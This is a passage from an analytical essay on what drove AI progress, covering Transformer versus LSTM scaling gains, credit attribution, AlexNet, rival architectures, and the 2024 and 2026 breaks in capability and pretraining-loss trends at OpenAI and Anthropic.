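Ho and colleagues had credited the Transformer with only a 7.2-fold gain, or about 20% of the total on the same logarithmic scale. Their formula allowed Transformers to reduce the avoidable error by a fixed percentage, but it did not allow this advantage to grow freely with compute. Their historical data could hardly show whether it does, since few people had trained very large LSTMs. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), a later estimate based on test scores, could not test this either, because it had too little data on baseline models at different amounts of compute.

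The larger estimate extrapolates far beyond the scaling experiments, in which the Transformers had at most 29 million parameters. By the usual approximation, training the largest took around 2 × 10¹⁷ operations, tens of thousands of times less than the 2023 level. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the difference between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, the estimated total ranged from 485 to 35,860. That calculation kept the LSTM curve fixed at a point within the range they had tested. Without that fixed point, the total ranged from 17 to more than 2 million. The Transformer and the better split remained the largest contributors in these scenarios, so the evidence for their importance is stronger than the evidence for the size of the total.

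The LSTM might also have scaled better with more tuning, since researchers have spent many years learning how to scale Transformers. But the experiments used passages of only 128 tokens (words or parts of words). Attention is particularly useful in long passages, so the tests may have understated the Transformer's advantage.

If the extrapolation is roughly right, a few innovations dominated, but their effect depended on growing compute, much as the effect of a bromeliad's tank depended on a wet forest. A researcher who compared the two designs using little compute would have found the Transformer useful but had little reason to expect a several-hundredfold gain. The gain became that large only after developers had increased their compute many times. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that for developers who stayed at about 10¹⁶ operations, all the decade's improvements together produced only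 about a 20-fold gain.

A single invention can also look like years of steady progress. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that if developers stopped improving the Transformer and only trained larger ones each year, the efficiency of these models relative to LSTMs would still grow by about 63% a year, because the gap between the two designs widens with compute. Their efficiency relative to other modern Transformers would not grow at all. A smooth historical trend in algorithmic efficiency could therefore come from one large breakthrough, and extending that trend into the future assumes that compute will keep growing.

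### Dividing credit when causes multiply

Even with perfect measurements, there is no unique way to divide credit between a new method and the compute that makes it effective. Suppose an AI system solves one problem an hour. A new method would raise that to four an hour, and ten times the compute would raise it to ten.

| | Old method | New method |
|---|---|---|
| Original compute | 1 | 4 |
| Ten times the compute | 10 | 40 |

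Together the changes add 39 problems an hour. If the new method came first, it added 3 and the compute then added 36. If the compute came first, it added 9 and the method then added 30. The method gets 8% of the credit if it came first and 77% if it came second, although the final system is the same. Of the 39 additional problems, 27 require both changes, so no experiment can assign them to one cause.

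The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised for dividing the winnings of a coalition, averages a cause's contribution over every possible order. For the method, this gives

½ × [(4 − 1) + (40 − 10)] = 16.5

or 42% of the 39 problems. The rule always gives a definite answer, but the answer depends on the scale of measurement. On a logarithmic scale, the method gets ln(4)/ln(40), or 38%, whichever change came first.

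Logarithms don't solve the problem of order when a method works better at larger scale, as the Transformer seems to. If the new method multiplied performance by 4 with the original compute but by 10 with more, the last cell of the table would contain 100 instead of 40. On the logarithmic scale, the method's share would be 30% if it came first and 50% if it came second.

Ho and colleagues used the Shapley value to divide credit for the improvement from a 2012 language model to GPT-3, which they date to 2021. They measured the improvement by perplexity, which indicates how uncertain a model is about the next word, and attributed 81% of it to larger models and more data and 19% to better methods. They also extrapolated gains in effective compute, estimating a factor of 22,000 from better methods and a million from additional compute. On a logarithmic scale, that gives methods 42%. The two estimates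 cover slightly different periods, but much of the difference arises because one divides the improvement in perplexity and the other divides the growth in effective compute. For image recognition, Ho and colleagues cite an earlier Shapley analysis by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu that attributed 25% to 70% of the improvement to better algorithms.

### What made AlexNet win?

The other famous breakthrough, AlexNet's win in the 2012 ImageNet contest, also combined several developments. AlexNet was a convolutional network, a design that detects the same small patterns anywhere in an image. Researchers had used such networks to read handwritten digits in 1989. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained theirs for five to six days on two graphics cards. Graphics cards, originally made for video games, do many simple calculations at once, which made it practical to train a network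 with 60 million parameters.

The data were also new. ImageNet appeared in 2009, and the contest gave entrants about 1.2 million labelled images for training. According to the software company Pinecone, researchers initially showed little interest in the dataset, and few believed more data would improve performance. But AlexNet's rivals had the same images, so the data alone cannot explain why it beat them. A network of that size may still have needed the images to win.

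Ho and colleagues describe a later experiment that separates some of these causes. In 2022, Andrej Karpathy rebuilt the 1989 digit-reading network at its original size but with modern training techniques, which cut its error rate by 60%. Poor training techniques therefore held back early networks, as did slow chips, though the result for such a small network may not apply to AlexNet.

AlexNet's error rate on ImageNet was about three to six years ahead of trend, depending on how progress is measured. The lowest error rate was 28.2% in 2010, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet*, and about 25.8% in 2011. AlexNet reduced it to 16.4%. At the earlier pace, that drop would have taken almost four years instead of one, a discontinuity of about three years. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* gives a discontinuity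 of four years using the logarithm of the error rate and six using the reciprocal.

A trend based on two contests is also sensitive to small changes in the results. If the 2011 winner had mislabelled 27% of the images, only slightly more than it did, the same three calculations would have given about 8, 10 and 14 years. The improvement in 2012 was much larger than in 2011, but we can't tell from these data whether a longer record would have contained other jumps of that size.

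AlexNet was also far less efficient than later versions of the same idea. A study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, cited by Ho and colleagues, found that the compute needed to match AlexNet's performance had fallen 44-fold by 2019. Much of the progress that people date from 2012 therefore came from later improvements by other researchers.

### Could another design have replaced the Transformer?

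The Transformer contributed the full gain of 352 over the LSTM only if researchers would otherwise have kept using LSTMs. If they would soon have found something equally good, the Transformer just brought that progress forward by a few years.

The older networks were hard to scale partly because they process text one step at a time, so they can't make full use of modern chips' ability to do many calculations at once. *ParaRNN* (Danieli, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by treating all the steps as one system of equations, starting from a guess and correcting every step in parallel. Three rounds of correction were enough for the networks tested. This made it practical to train adapted versions of the LSTM and a similar network, the GRU, with about 7 billion parameters. Their perplexities were 9.16 and 9.19, compared with 9.55 for a Transformer of similar size (lower is better).

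This suggests that slow training held back the older designs more than any inability to model language did. But the researchers had simplified the LSTM's internal connections, placed it inside a framework taken from modern Transformers, and added parts from Mamba2, a newer design. An ordinary LSTM from 2017 might not have done as well, even with parallel training. Mamba2 itself reached 8.62, the best result of the four.

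*xLSTM Scaling Laws* (Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) compared Transformers with xLSTM, a modern descendant of the LSTM, in 672 training runs. xLSTM had lower prediction error than Transformers trained with the same amount of compute, across almost five orders of magnitude of compute and in models of up to 7 billion parameters. Unlike the older LSTM in the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, it showed no sign of falling behind at larger sizes. The team has an interest in the result, since it includes Sepp Hochreiter, who co-invented the LSTM, and researchers at NXAI, a company that develops xLSTM. Still, the size of the study makes it hard to argue that only a Transformer can benefit from large amounts of compute.

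But average prediction error can hide important weaknesses. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained 64 models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters, including Transformers and three families of networks with a fixed-size memory. With one small addition, even the simplest of the three families matched or beat the Transformers on standard tests. He then gave the models a few statements about people's birth years, mixed with 500 unrelated tokens, and asked for one of the years. Every fixed-memory model did worse than Transformers of the same size, because it must already have stored the right detail, whereas a Transformer can look back at the original statement.

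The small addition, called a Canon layer, mixes each token's information with that of the three tokens before it. A fixed-memory network with an elaborate way of updating its memory did better than the simplest such network, but adding Canon layers to both made them nearly equal. The elaborate mechanism may therefore have helped mostly by mixing neighbouring tokens, which a much simpler component can do. Researchers had credited the conspicuous part of a set of changes, as biologists have done with several famous traits.

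Allen-Zhu also found that the differences between designs nearly vanished when 1.3-billion-parameter models trained on 100 billion tokens, and became measurable at 1 to 2 trillion. This supports the worry that small experiments can lead researchers to overlook innovations whose benefits show up only at larger scale. But artificial tasks designed to test particular skills had already revealed many of the differences in models with fewer than 100 million parameters, so a better test can sometimes substitute for more compute.

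In at least one close comparison, mixing the two approaches worked better than attention alone. In *Olmo Hybrid*, Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) replaced three quarters of the attention layers in a 7-billion-parameter Transformer with fixed-memory layers. The hybrid matched the original's score on MMLU, a test of academic and professional knowledge, with 49% less training data, a compute-equivalent gain of about 2. On prediction error, a more general measure, it matched the original with 35% less data, a gain of about 1.5. Developers have adopted similar mixtures. *Accelerating Long-Context Decoding in Large-Scale Hybrid LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) lists recent models, such as Qwen3.5 and Kimi-K3, that keep full attention in only a minority of their layers.

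Pure attention was therefore probably not the only workable route to large language models, but it is less clear that researchers would have found another by 2018 or 2020 without the Transformer. Those who built the modern rivals could draw on years of research on Transformers, including better training methods, cleaner data and software for running huge models on many chips.

### Do breakthroughs use up ideas?

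Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* that each AI breakthrough produces a burst of new ideas but also draws researchers towards a single approach, which leaves less variety from which to build the next one. They tested this on 7.2 million computer science papers from 1990 to 2025.

They treat each noun in a title or abstract as an idea. A noun counts as stable in a given year if it appears in at least ten papers that year and at least ten the next. It dies after three consecutive years without that status, and the active ideas are all those that have ever been stable minus the dead ones. The researchers then fitted the number of active ideas in year *t* with a curve that ecologists use for a population growing towards the limit its environment can support:

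*L*(*t*) = *n*₀ + *K*/(1 + *e*^(−*r*(*t* − *t*₀)))

Here *n*₀ is the starting level, *K* is the room for growth, *r* is the growth rate and *t*₀ is the year in which growth begins to slow. The model also allows the number of active ideas to shrink at a constant rate, *r*_d, from a later year, *t*_d. Lu and colleagues fitted this curve separately to three periods: the years before AlexNet, 2012 to 2017, and the years after the Transformer. The ceiling rose each time, but the number of active ideas later fell below it, modestly after AlexNet and severely after the Transformer. They see the start of another decline after large language models spread in 2022, but acknowledge that this period is too short for a firm conclusion.

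The curves are weak evidence for such cycles, because the researchers chose the breakthroughs before fitting them. The model has six adjustable parameters, and the period from 2012 to 2017 has only about six yearly observations, so a close fit was almost guaranteed. A stronger test would estimate the breakthrough dates from the data, or fit the same curves to periods that begin in arbitrary years and check whether those periods look less cyclical. Rabosky and Goldberg ran a similar check on the whale tree, using traits that had no real effect. The claim that stronger breakthroughs exhaust ideas faster also relies mainly on two cases, the declines after AlexNet and after the Transformer.

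Counting new nouns is also a poor way to count new ideas. "Attention" and "transformer" were both ordinary words in computer science before 2017, so the count may have missed the most important idea of that year. It could include a new product name even if the product contained nothing original. Lu and colleagues got similar results when they counted phrases instead of single nouns, which rules out some accidents of wording, but vocabulary still does not measure discovery. The count can also rise simply because researchers publish more, since the threshold stays fixed at ten papers. And language models kept improving after 2022, partly because developers trained them to reason at length before answering, so a shrinking vocabulary does not imply that progress in AI capabilities has slowed.

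They found a similar pattern in structural biology. New terms increased as cryo-electron microscopy, a method for imaging frozen molecules, became precise enough to show near-atomic detail. They increased again, less strongly, from late 2018, when the AI system AlphaFold first competed in a contest for predicting protein structures. This makes it less likely that the pattern is specific to computer science or to research funded by technology companies. But the researchers again interpreted the curves knowing which breakthroughs were famous, and they had no established explanation for a third rise that began in 2024.

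The evidence that attention has narrowed is stronger, because it does not depend on the fitted cycles. Lu and colleagues measured how unevenly papers concentrate on prominent keywords, using an index from 0 (perfect equality) to 1 (extreme concentration). The index stayed nearly flat for decades, including the years after AlexNet, then rose from 0.26 to 0.33 within eight years of 2017. Researchers changed subfield nearly 919,000 times, and 54% of those moves were into AI. Computer science has clearly concentrated on AI since the Transformer appeared. Researchers would have to compare fields that concentrated on one approach with similar fields that did not to find out whether this delays the next breakthrough.

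## What caused the breaks in AI's capability trends?

AI progress has sped up on two measures in recent years. Scores on tests of ability began to rise faster in 2024, around the time companies introduced reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. OpenAI's pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts unseen text after the first stage of training, began to fall faster in early 2026. Changes to what happens after pretraining almost certainly caused the first break, but it is unclear which of them mattered most. Delayed work at OpenAI probably explains part of the second, but the public evidence isn't enough to tell how much new methods or help from AI added.

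### The faster progress of 2024

The research group Epoch AI, in *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), looked for a change of pace in four measures. The first, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), combines results from many tests into one score. The second, a time horizon, comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. It is how long a person would take to do the software tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. The third combines several mathematics tests, and the fourth uses WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems.

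Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure, from a straight line to a hyperbola, and judged them by how well they predicted later results, because a flexible curve can fit the past well and still predict badly. For ECI, it first fitted each curve to results up to June 2024 and compared the predictions with later results. It then added the next result, refitted the curve and compared again. The main score was the typical error over the next six months.

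Progress had clearly sped up on three of the four measures. For those three, two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, gave the best predictions. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast, so the break was both a jump and an acceleration. But several smoothly accelerating curves predicted almost as well, so the data do not establish that the pace changed at one moment.

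WeirdML showed no acceleration. It gives a model only five attempts at each problem and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that companies had not trained models for such conditions. But WeirdML covers only about a year before reasoning models appeared, so the analysis could easily have missed a break. The other three measures concentrate on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. Progress may not have sped up as much on tasks without checkable answers.

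Epoch AI also warns that "reasoning model" is a loose label for several changes that came within a few months of each other. Companies used more compute to run models. They also used more reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to success. And the models began to produce long chains of intermediate text. Crediting "reasoning" with the break therefore risks treating several changes as one trait, as biologists did with the stinger.

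A further problem with the time horizon is that some tenfold increases are much easier than others. According to *METR Time Horizons*, the horizon used to double every seven months (about 3.3-fold a year) and later doubled about every three and a half months (roughly tenfold a year). METR first saw signs of the change in six data points, and results from later models confirmed it. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks taking 30 minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

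A steadily improving model family would appear to jump ahead as it crossed that easy range. But the jump would end at about 30 minutes, so the easy range can't explain why the horizon kept growing quickly for longer tasks.

### Ruling out better pretraining

*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) points out that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149, respectively, on an index of capability. If better pretraining had caused the difference, o3's loss should have been lower. *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (Techkoll, 2026) reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, describes the same pattern, with large-scale reinforcement learning bringing big gains on ECI and almost no change in loss.

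Comparing o3 with GPT-4o does not show how much each change that arrived with reasoning models contributed, because o3 had all of them and GPT-4o had none. The changes may not even have separate effects. Reinforcement learning teaches a model to use a long chain of reasoning, and without that training, extra compute when answering may achieve little. The credit for each would then depend on which came first, as it does for a new method and the compute that makes it effective.

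Open-weight models give a rough idea of how much progress comes from outside pretraining. Ivanov (2026), in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimated that when pretraining loss stays the same, open-weight reasoning models gain ECI points at 52% of the rate at which the best of them improve overall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). Ivanov is unsure whether this figure applies to the leading companies' models.

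### One innovation arriving at different times?

A November 2026 addition to *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024) separates the trend by company. The best ECI score across the industry began to climb about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024 because OpenAI's models started improving faster and took the lead. Anthropic's rate of improvement did not rise until late 2025, when it also roughly doubled.

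The industry's best score can hide this, as a made-up example shows. Laboratory A gains 10 points a year until year 2 and 20 a year after that, while Laboratory B gains 12 points a year until year 3 and 24 a year after that.

| Year | Laboratory A | Laboratory B | Best score | Gain in best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | – |
| 1 | 110 | 112 | 112 | 12 |
| 2 | 120 | 124 | 124 | 12 |
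| 3 | 140 | 136 | 140 | 16 |
| 4 | 160 | 160 | 160 | 20 |
| 5 | 180 | 184 | 184 | 24 |

Each laboratory had one sharp break, but the best score seems to accelerate gradually over three years, and its pace doubles only once. As nostalgebraist stresses, progress is not four times as fast as before, although someone who heard of two separate twofold accelerations might expect it to be.

Many people attribute Anthropic's break to coding agents, AI systems that help its staff develop the next models. Nobody offered that explanation for OpenAI's break in 2024, because agents were not good enough then. nostalgebraist therefore asks why the two breaks should have different causes. Anthropic may have adopted large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning a year after OpenAI did.

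Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic is useful for the same reason as comparing repeated origins of a trait, but there are only two cases, and they are not independent because Anthropic could watch what OpenAI did and hire people who knew how it worked. Anthropic also released a model with a reasoning mode, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, well before its trend changed. Reinforcement learning can therefore explain the timing only if its scale mattered more than its first use. That is plausible, but it makes the date of the innovation easier to adjust after the fact.

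The two explanations predict different trends at other companies. If reinforcement learning caused the breaks, each company's trend should steepen once, soon after that company scales it up. If coding agents caused the later break, companies with equally good agents should speed up at about the same time, including those that had already adopted reasoning. OpenAI's capability trend should then have steepened again.

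### METR's evidence from inside Anthropic

METR had far better access to Anthropic than nostalgebraist did. Its researchers interviewed staff and saw internal data on pretraining, reinforcement learning, training compute and the scores of unreleased models. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's conclusion that Anthropic's models had improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding period, with a plausible range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI doing research and development.

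Outsiders can check little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for the report's conclusions about risk. Anthropic said it did so to withhold information that could help other developers. METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

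Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the full version. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) reads the report as saying that progress may first have sped up for a mixture of reasons, but that automation is probably most of the reason it is still fast. The report's grounds for the second claim are redacted. On this reading, METR and nostalgebraist could both be right, with reinforcement learning starting the acceleration and AI assistance sustaining it.

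The evidence that METR could publish centres on AECI, an Anthropic version of the Epoch index. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), by a pseudonymous writer, redraws METR's graph in several ways. In one version, Anthropic's scores jump when its larger Mythos models arrive, then rise 1.63 times as fast as before. In another, the faster rise starts ten weeks after Mythos, at 1.69 times the earlier rate. Both fit the points fairly well. The larger models could explain the jump, in which case AI assistance would explain less of the improvement.

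Mowshowitz thinks the public models alone are compatible with a single jump at Mythos and no lasting acceleration. The unreleased models in METR's graph count against this explanation because they continue the faster trend. METR was also confident that training compute had not begun to grow faster, but it did not rule out every other cause. Two of the eleven researchers METR quotes mentioned hiring as a major factor, and one preferred an explanation that the report gives only as "[redacted non-AI factor]".

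METR's judgement still deserves some weight, partly because, as Mowshowitz notes, its team had not expected a substantial acceleration. Public summaries can also leave out a lot. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of the same report, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators.

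### How much help would researchers need?

Cotra argues that if AI assistance doubled the pace of progress, it must have much more than doubled researchers' output. Progress comes partly from larger training runs and partly from better methods, and AI assistance mainly speeds up the improvement of methods. If each normally contributes half of progress, and training compute grows as before, methods must improve three times as fast to double the overall pace. If methods contribute two thirds, they must improve 2.5 times as fast.

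Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. In a simple model where labour and experiments matter equally, the rate of discovery is proportional to

√(labour × compute for experiments)

With the same compute, doubling the rate of discovery takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine. Cotra therefore estimates a roughly four- to ninefold increase in effective labour. She raises this to about ten because ideas become harder to find as research advances. Anthropic staff estimate that their internal models make them about twelve times as productive, which is surprisingly close to Cotra's figure. But people can easily misjudge their own productivity, and Cotra describes her figure as very uncertain.

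Figures from OpenAI fit less well. Grendel1209 (2026), in *Grendel1209's Shortform*, points out that OpenAI researchers' use of AI rose by about 900% after July 2026 and code per contributor grew to about eight times its earlier level, but the number of experiments per researcher almost levelled off. Grendel1209 takes this as evidence against METR's conclusion, assuming that Anthropic's agents can't be far better than OpenAI's.

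This is fairly weak evidence, but it shows why neither tokens nor lines of code can measure research output. A fixed supply of chips would limit the number of experiments no matter how much work researchers could do, and AI might help them choose better ones. Whether such gains can lead to further gains is a separate question from what caused the acceleration so far.

### OpenAI's loss record

OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, published the company's pretraining losses on 22 November 2026. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that progress in prediction underlies progress in AI generally. Pachocki hopes that developers will use pretraining loss for shared safety standards.

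Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model sees the first three words and assigns a probability to "chocolate" as the next one. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, averaged over every token in the test text:

*L* = −(1/*N*) × Σ ln *p*ᵢ

Here *N* is the number of tokens and *p*ᵢ is the probability the model assigned to the correct token at position *i*. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. These correspond to typical probabilities of 37%, 40% and 47% for the correct token.

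*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) finds little difference in loss between GPT-4, from March 2023, and GPT-5.2, from the end of 2025, even though GPT-5.2 was far more capable. Loss then fell steeply from GPT-5.3 onwards. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, METR, 2026) puts the break in February 2026. Loss fell by 0.022 a year before the break and by 0.156 a year after it, about seven times as fast.

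The fall between February and November was about 0.12, which would have taken more than five years at the old pace. Under AI Impacts' formula, this is a discontinuity of between four and five years, too small for even the "moderate" category.

### Fitting a line with a bend in it

METR's estimate comes from a two-segment fit, which describes the data with two straight lines that meet at a break date, τ:

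*L*(*t*) = *a* − *b*₁*t* up to τ

*L*(*t*) = *a* − *b*₁τ − *b*₂(*t* − τ) after τ

The model has four parameters: the starting level *a*, the two rates of decline *b*₁ and *b*₂, and the break date τ. For each possible break date, a computer finds the values of *a*, *b*₁ and *b*₂ that bring the lines closest to the points, usually by minimizing the sum of the squared errors. It then keeps the date with the best fit.

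This procedure will find a break date even when there was no break. Suppose total progress after *t* years is *t*², which gives 0, 1, 4, 9, 16, 25 and 36 over six years. The pace increases by the same amount every year. The best-fitting straight line has a slope of 3 for years 0 to 3 and a slope of 9 for years 3 to 6, so a researcher could wrongly report that the pace tripled in year 3.

Choosing the break date from the data also makes a chance result more likely. With a single date chosen in advance, random noise will produce a significant break 5% of the time. With ten independent tests, the chance of at least one false break would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Neighbouring dates share most of their data, so the real figure would be lower than 40% but still above 5%.

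OpenAI published losses for only 13 models, and the steeper line is based on those from nine months of 2026. METR left an unreleased internal model out of the fit. Techkoll reports an acceleration of about four to ten times, depending on how METR fits the trend. A fall from a long plateau to well below 0.8 is unlikely to be noise, but the factor of seven and the February date are approximate.

The slope before the break is a more serious problem, because the early points do not lie near a straight line. Loss fell by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in about a year or less, which is at least half the pace of 2026. Loss then stayed almost level for most models until late 2025. The slope of 0.022 is an average of the steep fall and the plateau, so it does not describe either period.

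### Rival explanations for the fall in loss

At least four explanations could account for the faster fall, and they make different predictions.

| Explanation | What should happen to loss | What else should happen |
|---|---|---|
| A new method | It should be lower for the same training compute | Other companies should improve when they adopt the method |
| Delayed scaling and a backlog of research | It should fall quickly, then slow once the backlog runs out | A company that never paused should have no comparable break |
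| Help from AI | It should keep falling quickly while the assistants improve | Companies with similar assistants should speed up together |
| A measurement artefact | It should fall less, or not at all, on other text | Capabilities need not improve with it |

The pseudonymous writer gw (2026) proposes delay as the null hypothesis in *gw's Shortform*. On this account, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years while its researchers kept finding improvements. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described Spud, a model from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Once OpenAI had fixed its pretraining problems, it could apply the accumulated research and then use chips it had not yet put into one large run. The five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2 would leave time for such a run, since outsiders estimate that the largest ones take three or four months.

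GPT-4.5's history supports gw. This larger model from early 2025 had about the same loss as GPT-5.5 did a year later, according to Don't Worry About the Vase. OpenAI could already reach that loss by training a big enough model, so part of the fall in 2026 only regained it. Over the whole record, loss fell from 0.99 in 2022 to 0.76 in 2026, or roughly 0.05 to 0.06 a year. A long pause followed by a rapid fall can leave loss roughly where a steady trend would have put it.

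Scaling laws also suggest that the plateau was the unusual period. They have the same form as the curves fitted to Transformers and LSTMs, with *L*₀ for the unavoidable loss and *C* for effective compute, which also counts gains in efficiency:

*L* − *L*₀ = *A* × *C*^(−α)

The yearly fall in loss is then α × (*L* − *L*₀) × *g*, where *g* is the yearly growth in ln(*C*). To make the fall seven times as steep with the same α, *g* must grow at least sevenfold. If effective compute had been tripling every year, it would now have to grow each year by a factor of at least 3⁷, or almost 2,200. A ratio of seven is much easier to reach if *g* was close to zero before, as gw proposes. The alternative is a method that changes α, as the move to the Transformer seems to have done.

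The new method could be less conspicuous than a new kind of network. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on combinations of each year's public methods and public data from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, while better models and training techniques made it 3.7 times as efficient. The experiments were small and measured test scores instead of loss, so they do not explain the fall in OpenAI's loss, but they make better data a serious candidate. Raschka mentions the share of code in the training data as one of the unglamorous choices behind progress. OpenAI tests its models on its own code, so more code in training would reduce loss on this test by more than it improved prediction in general.

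The timing weakens the case that AI assistance was the original cause. dprkay guesses that improvements in pretraining methods take three to six months to show up in models. Most of the research behind a February 2026 model would then date from 2025, when agents could do less. AI assistance could have contributed more to later models. The effects may also overlap, since agents could help researchers work through a backlog faster.

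The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the graph's shape may be an artefact. Pachocki acknowledges that the test text is small, and OpenAI may not have corrected for a change in how its models split text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Such a change can alter the loss per token even if the model predicts the text equally well. For example, a total loss of 180 on a passage is 0.90 per token if the passage is split into 200 tokens, but 1.00 per token if it is split into 180 longer ones.

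This change might have hidden some progress after GPT-4 and made the plateau look flatter than it was. But it came in 2024, so it can't explain why loss began to fall faster in 2026. That could be a different artefact, for example if later models trained on text very similar to the test.

### Falling loss without a jump in ability

Techkoll reports that neither ECI nor METR's own index has a break matching the one in loss. METR's index comes from *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). In 2024, capability progress sped up while OpenAI's loss hardly moved, and in 2026 progress on loss sped up while the capability indexes stayed on trend.

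An artefact would easily explain the second mismatch, but three METR researchers offered another possibility in a note on 5 December 2026, which Techkoll summarises. Models also differ in how well they use additional output, such as longer reasoning, and the indexes let them produce a lot of it. Gains in that skill could have raised scores while progress in pretraining stalled. If those gains slowed just as pretraining progress resumed, scores could have risen fairly steadily throughout. METR presents this as a hypothesis and reviews such notes less thoroughly than its reports.

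ECI did not steepen a second time, even though OpenAI's staff also had capable coding agents in 2026. In the dispute about Anthropic, this favours nostalgebraist's explanation over AI assistance, but only slightly, because a recent and modest acceleration would be hard to see in noisy scores.

### Anthropic as a second lineage

*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 4 December 2026) includes Anthropic's own loss curve. According to METR's reading of the curve, reported by Techkoll, Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026. The change is less clear than at OpenAI, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling in earlier years while OpenAI's was comparatively flat. The companies use different test texts, so their loss levels are not directly comparable.

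The difference before 2026 is what gw's explanation predicts, since a company that had not stalled had less to catch up on and so had a smaller break. This difference suggests that much of the factor of seven reflects OpenAI's slow years. But delay at OpenAI can't explain why Anthropic's loss also fell faster. If that acceleration is real, something else contributed at one company or both. Possible causes include help from AI, better data, new chips, and a method that both companies discovered or copied.

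A second curve also makes it less likely that a flawed test explains the whole fall in loss, since a fault in OpenAI's test text would not affect Anthropic's. The public data can rule out better pretraining as the main cause of the 2024 break, and the 2024 change in tokens as the cause of the 2026 break. They can't distinguish a backlog of human research from new methods or AI assistance, because all three lower the loss that a company reaches with a given amount of compute.

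Raschka asks for OpenAI's graph with training compute on the horizontal axis. If the new models lie on the same curve as the old ones, more compute is enough to explain the fall. If they lie below it, better methods or data must have helped. Internal records could then show when researchers first proposed each improvement and whether AI contributed. To check for artefacts, developers could score their models on the same unseen prose and code, measuring loss per character so that differences in tokenization don't affect the comparison.

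The next few models will provide some evidence even if the companies release nothing else. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. Starting from a loss of 0.76, OpenAI would reach that range in five or six months at the 2026 pace, or in about three years at METR's estimate of the earlier pace. An early slowdown would favour gw's backlog explanation. Continued rapid progress would be harder to explain by a backlog, particularly if Anthropic kept up and neither company had begun to expand its training compute faster.

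## Does doubt about key innovations count against a discontinuous takeoff?

Doubt about key innovations weakens some arguments for a discontinuous takeoff, but it does not show that AI will improve smoothly. Few famous traits caused an evolutionary radiation by themselves, which is a reason to doubt that one insight will decide the course of AI, and to doubt anyone who names that insight in advance. But change can also be fast because several causes combine, an obstacle disappears, or progress speeds up further progress.

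Suppose a forecaster gives an abrupt takeoff a 20% chance, with 10 percentage points for a single decisive insight and 10 for all other routes. If the biological cases lead the forecaster to halve the chance of a takeoff through a single insight, the total falls to 15%. It would fall to 10% only if the full 20% had been assigned to that route.

The biological cases don't show how much to reduce confidence in a discontinuous takeoff. Biologists tested throat jaws and stingers because those traits were already famous, so the results show how often popular explanations fail, not how often thresholds occur. In several cases, the evolutionary burst was also real. Wrasse evolution did accelerate, even though the tests cast doubt on throat jaws as the cause.

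Innovations are hard to recognise in advance, but that doesn't support a gradual takeoff either. A biologist studying grasses 40 million years ago could neither have predicted the savannah nor ruled it out.

### Fast change without a key innovation

Mammals lived alongside dinosaurs for well over 100 million years, and most stayed small. In 2019 the palaeontologist Tyler Lyson and colleagues described fossils from Colorado that record what happened after the mass extinction 66 million years ago. Within about 100,000 years, the variety of mammals there had doubled and the largest were nearly as big as any from before the extinction. Within 300,000 years, the maximum body mass had tripled.

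Milk and hair were far older than this burst, so neither can explain its timing. The extinction had removed the large animals that competed with mammals or ate them, and new kinds of forest then supplied more food. The burst was abrupt compared with the earlier history of mammals, although no single new trait set it off.

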